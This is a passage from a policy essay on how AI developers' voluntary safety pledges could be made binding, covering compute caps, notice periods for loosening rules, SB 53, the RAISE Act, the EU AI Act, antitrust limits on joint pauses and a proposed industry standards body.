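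The main difficulty is deciding what counts as capabilities research. An experiment meant to make a model follow instructions more safely may also make it more useful. Larsen and Dean count any job that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that a crisp definition is hard to find and that many cases are borderline. The company would classify jobs first, using both staff and AI, and it would have a reason to label doubtful ones as safety work. It could also hide some of its chips, so an auditor would need to know how many it owns or rents.

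A cap set as a share of a company's computing power also weakens as the total grows. Suppose a company with 100 units of computing power caps capabilities research at 15 percent, cutting it from 64 units to 15. If the company later has 400 units, the same cap allows 60, almost as many as before the cut. An absolute ceiling would avoid this, but companies would find it harder to accept.

Anthropic regards information about its computing power as commercially sensitive, which makes voluntary disclosure less likely. But percentages reveal less than totals, and reporting audited percentages would give a pledge something close to the fixed number in a term limit. People could still argue about how the percentage was defined, but not about whether the company had reported 15 percent or 40.

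### Who has to agree to a change

Bakili Muluzi failed to abolish Malawi's term limit because he needed the votes of legislators who were free to refuse. Anthropic's managers need only their board's approval to change the Responsible Scaling Policy. A developer would come closest to a legislature's supermajority rule by requiring the consent of people whose careers don't depend on the chief executive.

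Anthropic could give its trustees a veto, instead of a right to be consulted, over any change that loosens the policy. OpenAI could do the same for its foundation's safety committee. Neither company would have to give up anything until a dispute arose. But the trustees and the committee are not fully independent of the companies they would check, and even the attorneys general who supervised OpenAI's restructuring gave up the profit cap in negotiations.

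Giving advance notice of a change requires less of a company than getting outside consent. A constitutional amendment is usually public for weeks or months before it is adopted, which gives party members, churches and unions time to learn that others also object. Anthropic promises only to publish a new policy by the day it takes effect. In May 2025 it loosened its security standard eight days before releasing the model that brought the standard into force. If it had given 30 days' notice on 14 May, the new wording would have applied from 13 June, and the company would have had to meet the old standard or postpone the release planned for 22 May.

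A company could also limit any loosening of its rules to models whose training has not yet begun. Similarly, under the US Constitution, a change to congressional pay can't take effect until after the next House election. Managers could still correct a bad rule, but not for the model they were about to release. The delay would also have to cover changes to the delay itself. Otherwise managers could remove the delay and then loosen the rules, as Bukele's allies did in El Salvador when they removed the waiting period and then the term limit.

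A company need not give notice or wait before making a rule stricter, and it should still be able to loosen one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz argues that if a company could never relax its rules, it would never adopt strict ones. But Mowshowitz wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event. Mowshowitz also wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular result shouldn't count, because otherwise people rushing to release a model will always find a reason why it doesn't.

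### Which promises does the law enforce?

Presidents usually gave up when several groups resisted at once. An evaluator's report could help a company's staff, customers and investors resist together, because they would all learn of a breach at the same time. Large customers could also insist on contracts that let them leave without penalty if their supplier loosened its safety rules, although few will do so if the supplier has the best model.

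Once a company's shares trade publicly, as Anthropic's now do, investors can sue over materially false statements that cost them money. A company that falsely said it was following its safety policy could therefore face a lawsuit from its shareholders. But securities law does less to keep a company from dropping the policy, because a company that announced the change truthfully would not have misled anyone.

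California, New York and the European Union have gone further and turned parts of companies' safety frameworks into legal duties.

| Rule | What a large developer must do | What it can still change | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The framework, if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
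| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours | The framework | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks; companies that sign the code also agree not to proceed if the risks are unacceptable | Its own criteria for acceptable risk, which it must justify to EU officials | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |

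California's SB 53 comes closest to enforcing a company's own commitments. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that ignores a duty to pause in its framework, but there is little to enforce if the framework states only an aim. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers. New York's original bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company's framework allowed it, but the final version dropped that rule.

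Many of the promises of 2026 therefore remain outside these laws. Amodei's experimental 14-day wait and Altman's pledge on evaluators appeared in an essay and a social media post, respectively. A state can't fine a company for dropping such a promise unless the company has written it into the framework it publishes under the law. This gives companies a reason to leave ambitious promises out of their frameworks.

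The EU code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but the duties in the AI Act apply to every company that sells a sufficiently powerful model in Europe. Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with those duties. The European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026, and it can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal. Each company defines the level of risk it considers acceptable, so the code, like SB 53, makes companies follow their own rules. Unlike under SB 53, European officials can challenge those rules as inadequate.

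The fines also differ greatly in size. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, $1 million is about eight minutes' revenue, while 3 percent of a year's revenue is about $2 billion. The publicity from an American penalty might still hurt a company, but the fine alone won't deter one that has a profitable model ready to release.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the California and New York laws, along with SB 315 in Illinois, as transparency measures suited to a time when the risks were unclear. Amodei now wants something closer to aviation regulation. Qualified outsiders would test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the others. The government could block a model that failed. A company could no longer escape the limit by rewriting its own policy, because the government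 would control the limit.

Congress has not passed such a law. In September 2026, opponents blocked federal AI bills, and OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require leading developers to admit embedded evaluators. Rubio-Licht (2026) notes in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that the Trump administration doesn't accept that AI poses the kind of risks the industry describes.

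States can also seek court orders against developers, as Florida did in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI in June 2026. An order can prohibit conduct instead of imposing a financial penalty for it, and a company that disobeys risks being held in contempt. But a judge must first find a breach of existing law, and breaking a public promise is not usually illegal unless the promise deceived someone. The lawsuit may also take longer than the model that prompted it stays in use.

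### When stopping helps a rival

The comparison with presidents is weakest on competition. When Uribe stepped down, his successor took over the same office under the same constitution. If one AI company stops development, its rivals don't inherit its obligations, and they may soon have the most capable model. Successful enforcement against one company can then leave the least careful one in the lead, which is why several companies have made their pledges conditional on what their rivals do.

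Suppose two companies would each get a payoff of 6 if both pause and 4 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 1 and its rival gets 9. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, since 9 is more than 6 and 4 is more than 1, yet both would prefer a joint pause to a race. Now suppose an agreement imposes a penalty of 4 on any company that races. If the other company pauses, racing brings 5, less than the 6 from pausing. If the other company races, racing brings 0, less than the 1 from pausing. Both companies therefore pause.

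Without such an agreement, appeals have done little. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the training of the most powerful models, but no laboratory paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Even a pause with a stated end requires each company to believe that its rivals have stopped too.

The penalties and checks that would make a joint pause work may also make it illegal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, but they condemn a few kinds without considering the reasons for them. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause is, on its face, an agreement by competitors not to develop or sell products.

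Felstead examines a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. They resume once they have reduced the danger to an agreed level. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, the antitrust risk is low because there is no agreement. A formal contract to pause carries a high risk. Separate contracts between each developer and the same auditor are easier to defend, but one developer's failed test would still restrict another's output.

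Good intentions may not be an antitrust defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial. A court might treat catastrophic risks to the public differently, but a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue even if the federal government approves of the pause. The lawsuit that followed Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down suggests that this risk is real.

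Federal agencies could publish guidance explaining when they would weigh a safety agreement on its merits. This would reduce the legal uncertainty, but it wouldn't bind the states or private plaintiffs. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If Congress required every developer to stop at a given threshold, compliance would not be a conspiracy. Companies in the United States would also no longer have to trust each other to stop, though American law can't require a Chinese company to do so.

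### A standards body

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. According to a CNN report cited by Rubio-Licht, the talks grew out of an essay that Hassabis published in July. Hassabis proposed an American-led organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers.

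FINRA has power because federal law requires most brokers to belong to a body of this kind, and a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. A broker that it expels can't simply carry on. If an AI body without such backing could only advise, companies could ignore it, and if its members agreed to keep failed models off the market, they might run into trouble for restricting output. Congress would therefore have to act to make the body much stronger than the companies' existing pledges.

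Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find faults but can't change a company's behaviour on their own. Testing becomes a "checkbox exercise" unless there are also agreed ways of measuring risk, a duty to fix what the testers find, and someone responsible for making sure that happens.

Musk suggested a different arrangement, in which American companies and three or four leading Chinese ones would test each other's models before release. A company's rivals would have a reason to look hard for dangerous flaws, just as politicians who hope to replace a president have a reason to defend the term limit. But rivals would also have reasons to exaggerate the flaws or to study the model for ideas. An independent referee would have to judge their findings, and companies would have to be willing to show competitors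 their unreleased models.

### The case for binding companies less tightly

Some people who want AI regulation also warn against setting detailed rules too early. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic supported only transparency laws at first. In 2023 and 2024, the company expected models to become dangerous but didn't know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A detailed law might have created useless paperwork while missing the real risks. Regulators also often know less than the companies they regulate. But by the time people understand a technology's effects, those effects may be hard to control, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

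Cotra's account of the science gives this objection more weight. If nobody can yet measure the risk of losing control of AI, a law that names particular tests may reward developers for training models to pass them. A threshold for computing power can also become outdated as companies learn to build better models with less computing power. These are good reasons not to write today's tests into a statute that takes years to amend. They are much weaker reasons to oppose notice periods, protections for evaluators and publication rights, which restrict how a company changes its rules but leave it free to improve them.

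Strict rules may also entrench the companies that already lead. If audits, security and legal advice cost every developer $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1 percent of revenue for a company earning $67 billion but 10 percent for one earning $500 million. SB 53 reduces this problem by applying its main duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million. A smaller, exempt company might still build a dangerous model, but few can currently afford the computing power.

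A joint pause or an industry-run standards body makes the same concern more serious, because the leading companies could set tests that suit their own methods or agree to slow down just as a newcomer was catching up. Felstead therefore wants only a narrow exception to antitrust law, with conditions that prevent companies from using safety as cover for collusion. Outside scientists and smaller developers would need a say in the standards, and the evidence behind a pause would have to be public enough for them to challenge it.

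A government with the power to block unsafe models could abuse it, for example by blocking a model because its maker had been disloyal. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes this risk easy to believe. Amodei's proposal would limit the power to the four named dangers and require an outside assessment, with safeguards against political favouritism. Companies would also need a quick appeal to a court, because even a few months' delay could ruin a business before a judge ruled.
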